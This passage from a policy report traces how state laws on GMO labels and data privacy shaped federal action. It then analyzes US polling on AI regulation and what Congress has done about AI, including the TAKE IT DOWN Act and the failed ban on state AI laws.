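Opponents raised about four times as much as supporters overall, and Monsanto, the largest seed company, gave about $8 million in California alone. Opponents' advertisements there attacked details of the measure, such as its exemption for restaurant meals, and claimed that it would raise a family's grocery bill by as much as $400 a year and invite lawsuits. Oregon's measure lost by 837 votes.

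Opponents' spending probably doesn't explain the whole decline in support for the food-labeling measures. In September polls, 61 percent of California voters and 66 percent of Washington voters favored them, but by election day support had fallen 12 points in California and 17 in Washington. Support for the gun background check measures fell about as far, even though their supporters had more money than their opponents.

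### Vermont's deadline

Vermont has no ballot initiative, but its legislature passed a labeling law in April 2014, by 28 to 2 in the Senate and 114 to 30 in the House. Connecticut and Maine had already passed laws that would take effect only if enough nearby states joined them. Vermont's law was set to take effect on a fixed date, July 1, 2016.

Trade groups sued, arguing in part that federal law already overrode Vermont's rule. The judge dismissed most of those claims because Congress had not clearly shown that it meant to displace state labeling laws, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Constitutional Implications of State GE Food Labeling Laws*. The companies then needed Congress to act before the deadline.

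In July 2015 the House voted 275 to 150 for a national standard of voluntary GMO labels (Food Safety News, *Congressional train rolling to pre-empt states on GMO labels*, 2016). A similar Senate bill got 48 of the 60 votes it needed on March 16, 2016. Two days later General Mills announced that it would label its products nationwide, because separate packages for Vermont would cost too much. Campbell Soup had made the same announcement in January, and Mars, Kellogg and ConAgra followed within days.

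Vermont's law had reversed the effect of the filibuster. For years, inaction in Congress had meant no GMO labels. Now it meant that Vermont's rule would take effect, so the companies needed the 60 votes. They got them by accepting a mandatory label with many exceptions. Pat Roberts, the Republican chairman of the Senate Agriculture Committee, and Debbie Stabenow, its senior Democrat, wrote the compromise. The Senate passed it on July 7 by 63 to 30, according to Morgan Lewis' *One Step Closer to a National GMO Labeling Law* (2016). The House approved it a week later by 306 to 117, and President Obama signed it on July 29, four weeks after Vermont's law took effect.

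### A mandatory label with exceptions

Under Public Law 114–216 (2016), manufacturers may choose among text, a symbol and a digital link, such as a code that shoppers scan with a phone. The law excludes restaurants and very small manufacturers and bars states from requiring a different label. It doesn't authorize civil penalties or let the Department of Agriculture recall unlabeled food.

The department's 2018 rule exempted more products, including foods in which tests can't detect modified DNA, such as refined oils and sugars. It also allowed each ingredient to contain up to 5 percent unintended modified material, compared with 0.9 percent in the European Union. *Roughly 80% of US food products will be labeled GMO by 2028* (Inklebarger, 2026) reports an estimate that these exemptions covered 70 to 80 percent of genetically modified foods. Companies had until January 2022 to comply.

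The department estimated that the national rule would bring benefits of $190 million to $565 million a year, mostly by sparing companies the cost of following different state laws. That is a rough measure of what preemption was worth to the industry, and several times what opponents spent on all four ballot campaigns.

In 2022 a federal court in California ruled against the rule's digital option, and in October 2025 an appeals court ruled against its exemption for highly refined foods (University of Arkansas Division of Agriculture, *9th Circuit Court tells USDA's Agricultural Marketing Service to rework bioengineered food*). In August 2026 the trial court ordered both provisions to end on January 1, 2028. Begley and Schultz (2026), in *Court Sets January 1, 2028 Deadline*, expect the department to propose replacements before then, so the final scope of the label is uncertain.

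A researcher who started from the 2013 poll and used Gilens's four-year limit could record the policy as adopted, since Congress required labels in 2016. Because most genetically modified food still carried no label, a stricter researcher would call the policy partly adopted and drop it from the sample. Neither classification would show that the federal law removed a stronger rule that one state had already put into effect.

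### From breach notices to general privacy laws

In April 2002 hackers broke into a California payroll database that held records on about 265,000 state employees. By September California had passed the first state law requiring businesses and agencies to tell people when an intruder obtains their unencrypted personal data. Other states took little notice until February 2005, when the data broker ChoicePoint disclosed that it had sold personal records to criminals posing as legitimate businesses. The company first notified about 35,000 Californians, the only people the law covered. After officials elsewhere protested, it notified about 110,000 more people.

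More than 20 states passed breach-notice laws in 2005. The last two states, South Dakota and Alabama, passed theirs in March 2018, almost 16 years after the first state did. Congress debated bills for a national standard for most of that time but never passed a general one.

California's broader privacy law began as a ballot initiative. Alastair Mactaggart, a San Francisco real estate developer, spent about $3 million to qualify a measure that would let people find out what data companies held about them and stop its sale. He agreed to withdraw the measure if the legislature passed a similar law by June 28, 2018. Both chambers did so that day with no votes against, and the governor signed the law within hours. Technology companies disliked the law but had a reason to prefer it to the initiative, because California's legislature can amend its own laws but generally can't change a law that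 voters have passed unless the measure allows it.

An initiative can therefore help a popular proposal without reaching the ballot. The threat of a ballot vote worked in California partly because legislators could remove it by passing a law themselves. Two years later, voters strengthened the privacy law through another initiative, which got 56 percent of the vote.

Virginia and Colorado passed general privacy laws in 2021, Utah and Connecticut in 2022, seven states in 2023 and seven more in 2024. With California's, that made 19, not counting a Florida law that applies mainly to very large companies. By June 2026, supporters of a federal standard counted 22, according to IANS's *US privacy bill triggers clash over AI and data* (2026). Most of the later laws resemble Virginia's, which leaves enforcement to the state attorney general. California's also lets people sue, but only over certain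 data breaches.

### Why the federal privacy bills failed

In a 2023 Pew poll, 72 percent of Americans wanted more regulation of what companies do with personal data. The question didn't name a policy, and members of Congress who agreed on the general aim disagreed on two points. Republicans and most businesses wanted a federal law to override state laws. Many Democrats and consumer groups wanted individuals to be able to sue companies that broke the federal law. Negotiators tried to trade one provision for the other.

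In July 2022 the House Energy and Commerce Committee approved the American Data Privacy and Protection Act by 53 to 2. The bill would have overridden most state privacy laws and allowed some private lawsuits. Both no votes came from California Democrats. Speaker Nancy Pelosi, also from California, said the bill did not guarantee the same protections as her state's law, and she never brought it to the floor. Maria Cantwell, the Democrat who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, thought its enforcement provisions were too weak.

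Cantwell and Cathy McMorris Rodgers, the Republican chair of the House committee, announced a new compromise in April 2024, the American Privacy Rights Act. It again traded preemption for private lawsuits. This time, House Republican leaders objected, especially to the lawsuits. Civil rights groups withdrew their support after the sponsors removed protections against discrimination from a later draft. The committee canceled its vote on June 27, minutes before it was due to start.

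The main federal privacy proposal in 2026 is the SECURE Data Act, a Republican bill. At a House hearing in June, supporters said companies needed one standard instead of a growing patchwork of state laws, and critics said the bill would weaken the stronger ones. Supporters described it as an extension of existing state laws, according to Law360's *House Panel Spars Over Who Benefits From Draft Privacy Bill*.

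Some privacy rules may pass separately. Roll Call's *Bipartisan changes expected to kids' internet safety bill* (2026) reported that later in June, key House members agreed to add privacy and data broker provisions to a children's internet safety bill. Captain Compliance's *Federal privacy legislation in 2026* (2026) counted 49 federal privacy bills by September. The company sells privacy compliance services and has an interest in making Congress look active on privacy, but even an accurate count would be little help in predicting whether any of the bills will pass.

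### How one state's rule becomes national practice

A company that sells nationwide can respond to one state's rule by following it everywhere, making a separate version of its product for that state, or no longer selling there. Suppose labeling every package costs a food company $2 million and keeping separate packages for Vermont costs $5 million. If the company wants to stay in Vermont, it will label everything. The state's size matters mainly when a company is deciding whether to leave, since most companies could afford to leave Vermont but few could afford to leave California.

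This explains why a state with 0.2 percent of the country's population could change packaging nationwide, and why privacy rules spread less completely through company practice. A website can offer privacy rights to Californians and withhold them from everyone else at little cost. Some companies chose not to. Microsoft, for example, extended the main rights in California's law to all its American customers. But a company can reverse a voluntary policy, so residents of other states had a reason to want laws of their own.

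Legislatures also follow neighboring states. *Bottom-Up Federalism* (Shipan and Volden 2006) studied how smoking restrictions spread among the fifty states between 1975 and 2000. For a state with four neighbors, each additional neighbor with a restriction raised the odds of adopting one in a given year by 59 percent. Learning from a neighbor's experience could explain this, and so could economic competition, because a restaurant owner has less to fear from a smoking ban if the next state has one too. *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion* (Shipan and Volden 2008) studied the 675 largest cities and found evidence of both, as well as imitation of larger cities and pressure from state governments.

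### When industry asks for a federal law

Businesses that have opposed regulation may ask Congress for it once states begin to regulate. DeShazo and Freeman (2007), in *Timing and Form of Federal Regulation*, call this defensive preemption. They draw on earlier research that attributed the first major federal air pollution laws partly to car makers and soft coal producers, who feared inconsistent and increasingly strict state rules. Companies have made a similar case for overriding state AI laws.

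DeShazo and Freeman applied the idea to climate change, where states had adopted emissions rules while Congress did little. Industry wanted uniform rules to replace the state ones. Environmental groups were also dissatisfied, because action by some states could not solve a global problem, and state governments wanted other states to share the costs. DeShazo and Freeman call the point where both sides want federal action the "regulatory sweet spot."

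They expected Congress to adopt a cap-and-trade law soon, which would limit total emissions and let companies trade permits. The House passed one in June 2009 by 219 to 212, but the Senate never voted on it. Their evidence is a case study of what interest groups wanted, and that demand produced a serious bill but not a law.

Food labels fit the theory better than data privacy does. Some supporters and some opponents of labeling had called for a federal law to prevent a confusing mix of state rules, and the companies had a deadline. The two sides could also settle on a mandatory label that was easy to make inconspicuous. On privacy, both sides want a federal law, but businesses want it to limit what states can require, while consumer groups want it to set a minimum that states can exceed. There is also no deadline. Large companies have complied with California's law since 2020, and the many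 state laws modeled on Virginia's are fairly easy for them to accept.

### When state action relieves the pressure

A state law can also make federal action less likely by satisfying the people who most wanted a law. Shipan and Volden tested this between cities and states, looking at whether city smoking laws made state laws more or less likely. They distinguish a snowball effect, in which each local law makes a state law more likely, from a pressure valve effect, in which local laws satisfy the most committed supporters and leave state legislators with less reason to act.

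They tracked three kinds of smoking restriction in every state and recorded the share of each state's population that lived in cities with similar local laws. On average, local laws had no clear effect on whether the state adopted a restriction, but the estimated effect was negative in states with less professional legislatures and positive in states with more professional ones. On an index of professionalism from 0 to 1, the estimated effect of local coverage on a state's log-odds of adoption was −4.54 + 14.03 × the index, which is negative below about 0.32 and positive above it.

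The table shows the estimated chance that a state would restrict smoking in restaurants in a given year, with legislators' salaries as the measure of professionalism.

| Legislators' annual salary | No local coverage | Half the population covered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | near 0% |
| $35,000 | about 2.5% | about 2.5% |
| $70,000 | under 2% | over 16% |

Shipan and Volden attribute the contrast to the time and staff that professional legislators have for studying what cities have done. The pressure valve effect was stronger in just over half the states. Local laws also seemed to make state action more likely where health organizations were among the ten most influential lobbies, and less likely where they were not in the top twenty. The evidence for this is weaker, because the pattern held for only one of the three policies when Shipan and Volden analyzed them separately.

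These results apply to Congress only by analogy. Congress has more staff and longer sessions than any state legislature, so the professionalism result alone would predict that state privacy laws make a federal law more likely. State laws did help bring major privacy bills before Congress. But California's representatives also had a state law to protect, and in 2022 they helped stop the federal bill. Shipan and Volden anticipated a similar effect, writing that communities benefiting from a local policy may resist a statewide one.

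Congress also influences the states. McCann, Shipan and Volden found that national debate made states with less professional legislatures and weaker health lobbies less likely to pass their own reforms, according to the USC Bedrosian Center's *Are States the Little Engines that Could?* Legislators there may have hoped that Congress would settle the issue. A long debate in Congress can therefore delay a popular proposal in the states least likely to act, even if it encourages other states.

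## What Americans tell pollsters about AI rules

Polls on AI rules find majorities about as large as those for gun background checks and Medicare drug price negotiation. Around 80 percent of Americans prefer safety rules to faster development, and 70 to 80 percent favor most proposals for testing AI systems. About two thirds are in favor when pollsters ask simply about more regulation. Very few people name AI as the country's most important problem, although the share who want the president and Congress to prioritize AI tripled between December 2025 and October 2026.

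### Support by kind of proposal

Questions about regulating AI in general get some of the smaller majorities. According to Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 66 percent of Americans wanted more regulation of AI in early October 2026 and 12 percent wanted less. Ten months earlier, 60 percent had wanted more. Even among people who love the technology, 57 percent did. In an Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) survey of 1,330 adult citizens in February and March, 65 percent said the government had done "too little" to regulate AI. Axios' *Vanderbilt poll finds bipartisan support for AI regulations* (2026) reports less support in a March poll by Vanderbilt University, with 56 percent of Democrats and 61 percent of Republicans in favor of regulating AI.

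People agree more readily that AI rules are important. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, a national survey of adults released on September 30, 2026, found that 91 percent thought it was very or somewhat important for the country to establish guardrails for AI. But people can think so without supporting any particular law.

Support for testing depends partly on who does it. Gallup asked who should test AI systems in a survey for the Special Competitive Studies Project, a nonprofit that promotes American leadership in technology. Vigers and Lall report in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* that 72 percent wanted independent experts to test them before release, 48 percent wanted the government to and 37 percent wanted the companies to. Respondents could choose more than one.

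Government testing drew more support in a University of Maryland survey of 1,202 adults in July and August 2025. The Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that 79 percent wanted certain AI programs to pass a government test before use, and 78 percent wanted the government to audit those already in use. These programs make decisions about people in areas such as hiring, banking and health care. Bills on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, often address different dangers.

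The AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favors regulation, surveyed 1,007 likely voters about those models on June 10 and 11, 2026. Its report, *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), found that 71 percent supported mandatory safety testing before release and 13 percent opposed it.

Support for an AI regulatory agency is high when pollsters offer no alternative regulator. A Harris Poll and HarrisX survey for Harvard's Center for American Political Studies found that 74 percent of voters wanted a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI, according to MediaPost's *Most US Voters Want Strong AI Regulation* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence agency and safety rules have overwhelming support, poll shows* reports that voters in political battlegrounds also overwhelmingly favored a new federal agency.

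Support for an agency is much lower when people can choose among several regulators. When Navigator asked respondents to pick the three entities they most trusted to regulate AI, a third picked a new federal agency similar to the Food and Drug Administration, while 48 percent picked independent experts outside government and industry. Voters in a December 2025 Fox News poll split over who should oversee AI, with 28 percent choosing the tech industry, 26 percent state governments and 24 percent Congress. The 74 percent therefore probably includes many people who want some neutral regulator but would disagree about which one.

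Approval before release goes further than testing, because the government could keep a model off the market. The AI Policy Institute asked likely voters whether government review of the most capable models should be required or voluntary, and they chose required review by 65 to 22 percent. President Trump had taken the voluntary approach on June 2, when he signed an executive order asking developers to submit their models, the Miami Herald reported. Fewer people want a halt. When Quinnipiac offered four options on the pace of AI development, 47 percent wanted companies to slow down, and 30 percent wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety.

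Rules on deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video made with AI) have about as much support as government testing. In the Maryland survey, 80 percent favored banning deepfakes from political campaign advertisements, down from 84 percent in 2024, and 80 percent favored requiring labels on all publicly shared deepfakes, down from 83 percent. The pollsters first told respondents that campaign advertisements had already used deepfakes to show politicians doing things they had not done, according to the Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Regulating Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. This may have raised support, but the statement was true, and supporters of a ban would make the same point in a campaign.

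### Questions that mention a cost

Support for a policy often falls once a pollster mentions its drawbacks, but support for AI safety rules stays high when the drawback is slower progress. In the Gallup survey, 80 percent wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed development, while 9 percent preferred developing AI as quickly as possible with fewer rules. Quinnipiac found 86 percent in favor of requiring companies to meet independent safety standards even if development slowed, and 9 percent against. In a May 2026 Fox News poll on priorities for regulation, 80 percent of registered voters chose protecting the public interest and 19 percent chose promoting innovation (Balara 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*).

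But most respondents may not see slower development as a drawback. In October 2026, 64 percent of Americans thought AI was developing "too fast", according to Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026). Many of them would presumably count a slowdown as another benefit of the rules.

Gallup also asked about maintaining rules, which implies that they already exist. Status quo bias therefore favors the rules in the poll, but it makes a new federal law harder to pass in Congress. The Gallup figure is good evidence that people would oppose weakening AI rules, but weaker evidence that they would support any new law, especially since Gallup did not ask which rules they had in mind.

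Losing a technological lead to China is a more meaningful sacrifice, since 79 percent of Gallup's respondents said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. Change Research asked 2,702 registered voters in April 2026 to choose between that lead and stricter rules. Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, reports that a majority chose stricter rules, but says only that more Republicans wanted regulation than opposed it. Support looked stronger in a December 2025 Fox News poll, where 8 in 10 voters favored a careful approach to AI over rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. However, the question did not say that the United States would lose its lead.

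The Maryland survey gave respondents arguments for and against testing and audits, which experts from each side had reviewed, before asking for their view. Between 59 and 69 percent found the opposing arguments convincing, including the claim that excessive caution would hurt innovation. The arguments in favor convinced 77 to 84 percent, and 79 percent then backed the government test, compared with 81 percent in the same program's 2024 survey. Support that remains after people hear both sides is probably not just a first reaction. This stability is not unique to AI, since KFF found it on drug prices in a similar exercise.

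The people surveyed had not seen months of advertising against a particular bill. Support for background checks in Maine and Nevada fell when pollsters described the actual measures, and fell again during the campaigns. Most AI polls still ask about general ideas, not specific bills. A bill would have to say which models it covers, who tests them and what happens when one fails, and opponents could attack those details.

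### How the wording changes the answer

The AI Policy Institute's survey is useful for measuring wording effects because it put similar questions to the same sample in several formats.

| Format | Question | In favor | Opposed or chose the alternative | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agree or disagree | The most powerful systems should have a guaranteed off switch | 86% | 6% | 9% |
| Agree or disagree | Companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show control | 82% | 8% | 10% |
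| Choice of two | Mandatory standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |
| Choice of two | Required or voluntary review | 65% | 22% | 13% |
| Choice of two | Government-led or company-led standards | 62% | 24% | 14% |
| Support or oppose | Mandatory safety testing before release | 71% | 13% | 16% |
| Support or oppose | Federal national-security testing | 59% | 23% | 18% |

The highest figures come from the agree-or-disagree items, which are the most exposed to agreement bias. These items also state goals few people would reject, without saying how to achieve them. The 78 percent for mandatory standards is higher because the alternative was weak: no regulation, with users responsible for all illegal activity. The majority drops to between 62 and 65 percent when the alternative is voluntary review or company-led standards, which many politicians and companies support.

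Support for banning data centers depended on the alternative offered. The ban drew 57 percent when the only other option was a local data center with no AI rules, but 38 percent when that option came with safety rules and job protections. The institute concludes that voters object most to the absence of rules. Many people may instead be choosing whichever option sounds more moderate.

The unsure responses also affect whether a majority counts as lopsided. Required review had 65 percent support among all respondents, below the usual cut-off of about 70 percent, but 75 percent among the 87 percent who chose a side. A pollster who offers no "not sure" option will report a larger majority from the same public. In Demand Progress' *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025), 20 percent were unsure whether AI could be used in dangerous ways in the next few years, even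 after they were given examples such as weapons and blackmail. With so many people undecided, a later campaign could move opinion in either direction.

A policy with 80 percent support would be only six or seven percentage points more likely to be adopted than one with 65 percent support. This estimate assumes that the chance of adoption rises in a straight line between the rates in the Gilens data for narrow majorities and for 80 percent support.

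### Parties, age groups and sponsors

Majorities of both parties favor AI rules in nearly every poll, but the gap between the parties varies a lot. The Reuters/Ipsos figures in the table come from a six-day poll of registered voters that ended on October 5, 2026, as reported in *美國選民憂 AI 威脅，近六成批川普與國會未嚴肅看待* (2026) on the Taiwanese news site 蕃新聞.

| Poll | What respondents favored | Democrats | Republicans |
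|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters/Ipsos, October 2026 | Stricter government regulation of AI | 80% | 61% |
| Navigator, October 2026 | More regulation of AI | 74% | 61% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Formal review before release | 76% | 64% |
| Gallup | Keeping safety rules even if development slows | 88% | 79% |
| Fox News, May 2026 | Protecting the public interest over promoting innovation | 83% | 77% |
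| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Mandatory standards over no regulation | 82% | 77% |
| University of Maryland, 2025 | Government test for decision-making AI | 81% | 84% |
| Vanderbilt, March 2026 | Regulating AI | 56% | 61% |

The two widest party gaps are on questions about stricter or additional regulation, and the gaps are mostly narrower on safety questions. The Vanderbilt poll is an exception. Question wording also affects the size of the gap. The AI Policy Institute calls party differences negligible and puts the widest gap in its survey at 11 points, on export controls, but the Miami Herald reported a 12-point gap in the same survey on a formal review process. In the institute's support-or-oppose version of that question, Republicans were two points more favorable than Democrats.

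Party gaps could widen if AI becomes a campaign issue, as they did for background checks in Maine. In November 2026, 56 percent of registered voters disapproved of President Trump's handling of AI and 26 percent approved (EconoTimes, *Poll Finds 56% Disapprove of Trump's Handling of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Voters who judge AI policy by their view of the president may come to disagree about rules they now agree on. A month earlier, though, a third of Republicans told Reuters/Ipsos that the administration was not taking the risks seriously enough.

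Age divides people more than party does in several polls. In the Fox News poll, 66 percent of voters under 30 and 88 percent of those 65 and over put protecting the public ahead of innovation. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 50 percent of respondents under 35 preferred required review to voluntary review, compared with 65 percent of all respondents. Older people vote at higher rates, so polls of all adults may understate support for AI rules among people who vote.

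Advocates paid for some of these polls, but those polls don't consistently show higher support. The AI Policy Institute's 78 percent for mandatory standards is close to the 80 percent in the Fox News poll, which a Democratic and a Republican firm conducted together, and below Quinnipiac's 86 percent. Navigator, a Democratic-aligned project, found 66 percent for more regulation, lower than all three. The sampling also differed, since the institute used volunteers from online panels and Fox News drew a random sample from voter files. Sponsors probably influence the choice of questions more than the results. An advocacy group has little reason to ask whether people would accept higher prices or fewer free AI services in exchange for safety rules.

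### Where AI ranks among voters' concerns

People can favor a rule without caring much about it, so pollsters also measure how important people consider an issue. Gallup regularly asks adults, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" and lets them answer in their own words. Gallup's *Most Important Problem* has no category for AI alone. The nearest one, "Advancement of computers/technology", got 1 percent of mentions in August and September 2026. In September, 30 percent named the government or poor leadership, 13 percent named inflation and 10 percent named immigration.

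Earlier in the year, the technology category had rounded to zero in every month except April. Gallup (2026) interviewed 1,200 adults in July, so a share that rounds to zero is about five people at most. The measure can miss people who worry about AI for a particular reason, since someone who fears losing a job to AI might answer "unemployment". Guns and gun control also rounded to zero in September, although the issue has determined how some senators voted.

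Answers shift much more when the question offers a list of issues. Navigator asked people to choose the five issues that the president and Congress should focus on.

| Date | Chose AI among their top five issues |
|---|---|
| December 2025 | 7% |
| August 2026 | 11% |
| September 2026 | 16% |
| October 2026 | 21% |

By October, AI was level with crime and taxes but far behind inflation (61 percent), jobs and the economy (44 percent) and health care (41 percent). Other lists ranked it lower. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports that AI came last of 13 issues in a September poll of 1,502 registered voters. A new group launched by Alex Bores, a New York politician who had been a leading target of the AI industry in his failed run for Congress, sponsored the poll. An advocate of AI rules would have had no reason to publicize that ranking if the poll had shown a higher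 one.

In the last days before the November 3 midterm elections, voters' main priorities were the economy, health care and the war with Iran (Saad, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*, 2026). In a poll by the Associated Press and the research organization NORC, respondents also put the economy and living costs well ahead of AI (EconoTimes, *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms*, 2026).

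Inflation and the economy were still among Americans' leading concerns after the election, according to a Gallup poll of 1,002 adults taken November 4 to 19 and reported in EconoTimes' *U.S. Satisfaction With Country’s Direction Falls to 18% in Gallup Poll* (2026). A few days later, The Economist/YouGov (2026) asked 1,623 citizens which party would better handle foreign policy, the economy, crime, and taxes and spending, but did not include AI among those issues. Navigator's October poll predates the election, so it can't show whether the rise in attention to AI outlasted the campaign.

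### Whether more attention would force action

Many people who work on AI policy expect the salience of AI to keep rising and politicians to do what the public wants in response. The Navigator trend is the best evidence that salience will keep rising. AI gained about five points a month from August to October, more than any other issue on the list gained during the year. The causes may also last. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad 2026) reports that the share of workers who worry that technology could make their jobs obsolete rose seven points in a year, to 27 percent. In the October Reuters/Ipsos poll, 84 percent of voters saw AI as a threat to American workers, compared with 74 percent for competition from foreign workers and 60 percent for illegal immigration. If AI becomes as salient as jobs or health care, politicians will have more reason to act on it. State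 laws have tended to match the majority more often on issues with more news coverage.

The sharp rise in the share of people who make AI a priority could also fade. Opinions of AI were stable over the same period. In September, Quinnipiac found that 53 percent of adults expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March. Quinnipiac's release noted recent warnings about rogue AI agents, and attention that follows alarming news can fall when the news stops. Even the attention that followed the Newtown shooting did not produce a federal law on universal background checks.

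Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, accepts that AI will probably become unpopular and that pressure to regulate it will grow. But he argues in *Seductive Salience* that once AI is a prominent political issue, debates about it will mostly be about other political conflicts. AI affects people through complicated systems, so voters will find it hard to tell what it has caused. If unemployment rises for any reason, many will blame AI. Politicians will attach AI to causes they already have. Leicht's example is Senator Bernie Sanders, whose opposition to large corporations led him to support a pause in AI development. On this view, support for AI laws will depend less on the actual risks of AI than on how voters feel about the economy and whether politicians find AI a useful way to talk about it.

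Some poll results fit Leicht's account. Navigator found that 49 percent of people who felt uneasy about their finances or the national economy were more anxious than hopeful about AI, compared with 29 percent of people who felt confident in either. The correlation doesn't show that economic worry causes anxiety about AI, since people with insecure jobs may have good reason to fear automation. Still, a fall in inflation or unemployment could reduce the pressure for AI rules even if the technology became more dangerous.

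Leicht also thinks public attention is more useful for stopping a policy than for designing one. Artists, AI safety advocates and conservative populists together defeated proposals for a moratorium on state AI laws, but they agreed on little about what Congress should do instead. He therefore recommends that lawmakers and companies negotiate rules that need technical precision, such as frontier safety rules, away from public attention. He acknowledges the democratic objection that this delays the public's say, but answers that elected officials should have a chance to produce a policy for voters to judge.

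Supporters of regulation object that companies will spend heavily to avoid any rules, so only public pressure can move them. Leicht replies that supporters are well funded and already have access to policymakers, and that companies have an incentive to compromise now because angry voters might demand harsher rules later. The history of other issues partly supports the objection. Culpepper found that business did best on issues that attracted little public attention, and Congress usually did nothing about the bills in Burstein's sample that attracted little attention. The incentive Leicht describes also depends on a credible threat that public attention will rise.

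If politicians follow the public on issues that get a lot of attention, rising attention to AI should increase the odds of the proposals that polls describe, such as testing and required review. If Leicht is right, it should increase the odds that Congress passes some AI law, perhaps on jobs or data centers, more than the odds of any of those proposals. If the economy improves, polls could help show which view is right. Attention to AI would support Leicht if it fell along with worries about jobs and prices, but if it stayed high, that would suggest voters care about AI itself.

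## What Congress has done about AI

Congress has put most of its AI law into the annual defense bill, the National Defense Authorization Act, where most voters wouldn't notice it. *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* (Kraus, 2026) traces this pattern back to the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. The 1,259-page bill that became law in December 2025 has at least 16 sections on AI or automation. One orders the Pentagon to create a framework for testing and securing its major AI systems. Another bars it from using models made by the Chinese company DeepSeek, and a third sets up a committee of senior officials to plan for far more advanced AI. These sections mostly govern the AI that the government buys and uses. They don't require companies to test a model before releasing it to the public, a requirement that 71 percent of likely voters supported in the AI Policy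 Institute's June poll.

Bills that regulate private companies have a much poorer record. Members of both chambers had introduced dozens of AI bills by September 2026 (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by mid-September. If members of the 119th Congress (2025 and 2026) introduced between 60 and 100 AI bills and only one became law, the success rate is 1 to 2 percent, about the same as for all bills in the 118th Congress. Counting sections of defense bills would raise the number of enacted measures for both Congresses. For example, the 118th Congress's last defense bill gave the National Security Agency's AI Security Center a basis in law.

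### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump signed on May 19, 2025, is the clearest case of Congress passing an AI rule that a large majority wanted. The act makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including realistic fakes made with AI. The maximum sentence is two years in prison if the victim is an adult and three if the victim is a minor. Websites and apps that host users' posts must remove such images within 48 hours of a victim's request, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces that duty, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025).

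The Senate passed the bill unanimously in February 2025, and the House passed it in April by 409 to 2. The two no votes came from Republicans Thomas Massie of Kentucky and Eric Burlison of Missouri.

Eight months before the law, YouGov polled 1,136 registered voters for Tech Policy Press (2024). Asked whether social media platforms should have to remove AI-generated intimate images as soon as someone reports them, 77 percent said yes and 5 percent said no. Among respondents who saw the term "sexually explicit digital forgeries" instead, 87 percent said yes. Only 56 percent supported criminal penalties, while 15 percent opposed them and nearly a third were unsure. Congress enacted both parts in the same bill, so the criminal penalties passed as easily as the more popular removal rule.

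The positions of organized groups explain the result better than the polls do. Meta, Google, Microsoft, TikTok, X and Amazon publicly backed the bill, according to Privacy Daily's *House Passes Take It Down Act on Near-Unanimous Vote Despite Privacy Concerns* (2025). Two trade associations that often oppose technology laws, NetChoice and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, took no public position. Civil liberties groups objected, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which warned that the removal rule would push platforms to monitor private messages, even encrypted ones. Gilens's index of powerful lobbies would probably have shown supporters and no opponents.

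Even with this support, the TAKE IT DOWN Act took two Congresses to pass. In the 118th, the Senate passed it unanimously, but the House never voted on it. Its sponsors, Republican Ted Cruz of Texas and Democrat Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota, tried again in 2025. This time First Lady Melania Trump held a public meeting with victims, and the president promised in a speech to Congress to sign the bill, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Applauds Presidential Signing of the TAKE IT DOWN Act*. House Speaker Mike Johnson and Majority Leader Steve Scalise also backed it. Both had opposed the Kids Online Safety Act, a broader bill on how platforms treat minors, in 2024, so concern for children was not enough to win their support.

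The act also required little new of companies. Nearly every state already had a law against publishing intimate images without consent, and 30 states explicitly covered sexual deepfakes. Large platforms already removed reported posts for other reasons. A House committee aide cited the act as a model of AI legislation aimed at concrete harms.

The criminal part of the law lists real images and digital forgeries separately, but the removal part mentions only "intimate visual depictions." The Congressional Research Service notes that a court could conclude that platforms have no duty to remove deepfakes, although the law's definitions suggest that they do. This uncertainty may matter when recording whether the public got what it wanted.

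### The ban on state AI laws

In May 2025 the House narrowly passed President Trump's tax and spending bill, which included a clause blocking state regulation of AI for ten years. Since this was a reconciliation bill, the clause needed a link to the federal budget, so Senate Republicans rewrote it to take federal broadband and AI funding from states that regulated AI.

The ban was the top priority of Microsoft, Meta and other large technology companies, and two White House advisers, David Sacks and Michael Kratsios, supported it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025). Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Now* lists state legislators from all 50 states, 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors among the opponents.

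Cruz, who led the push for the ban in the Senate, tried to save it by bargaining with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who feared it would undermine state laws on children's safety. They agreed to shorten the ban to five years and exempt certain laws. The agreement collapsed during an all-night voting session, and Blackburn joined two Democrats and another Republican in offering an amendment to remove the clause. The Senate adopted the amendment by 99 to 1 early on July 1. Cruz voted for it, and only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican who opposed the whole budget bill, voted against it, according to PBS's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*.

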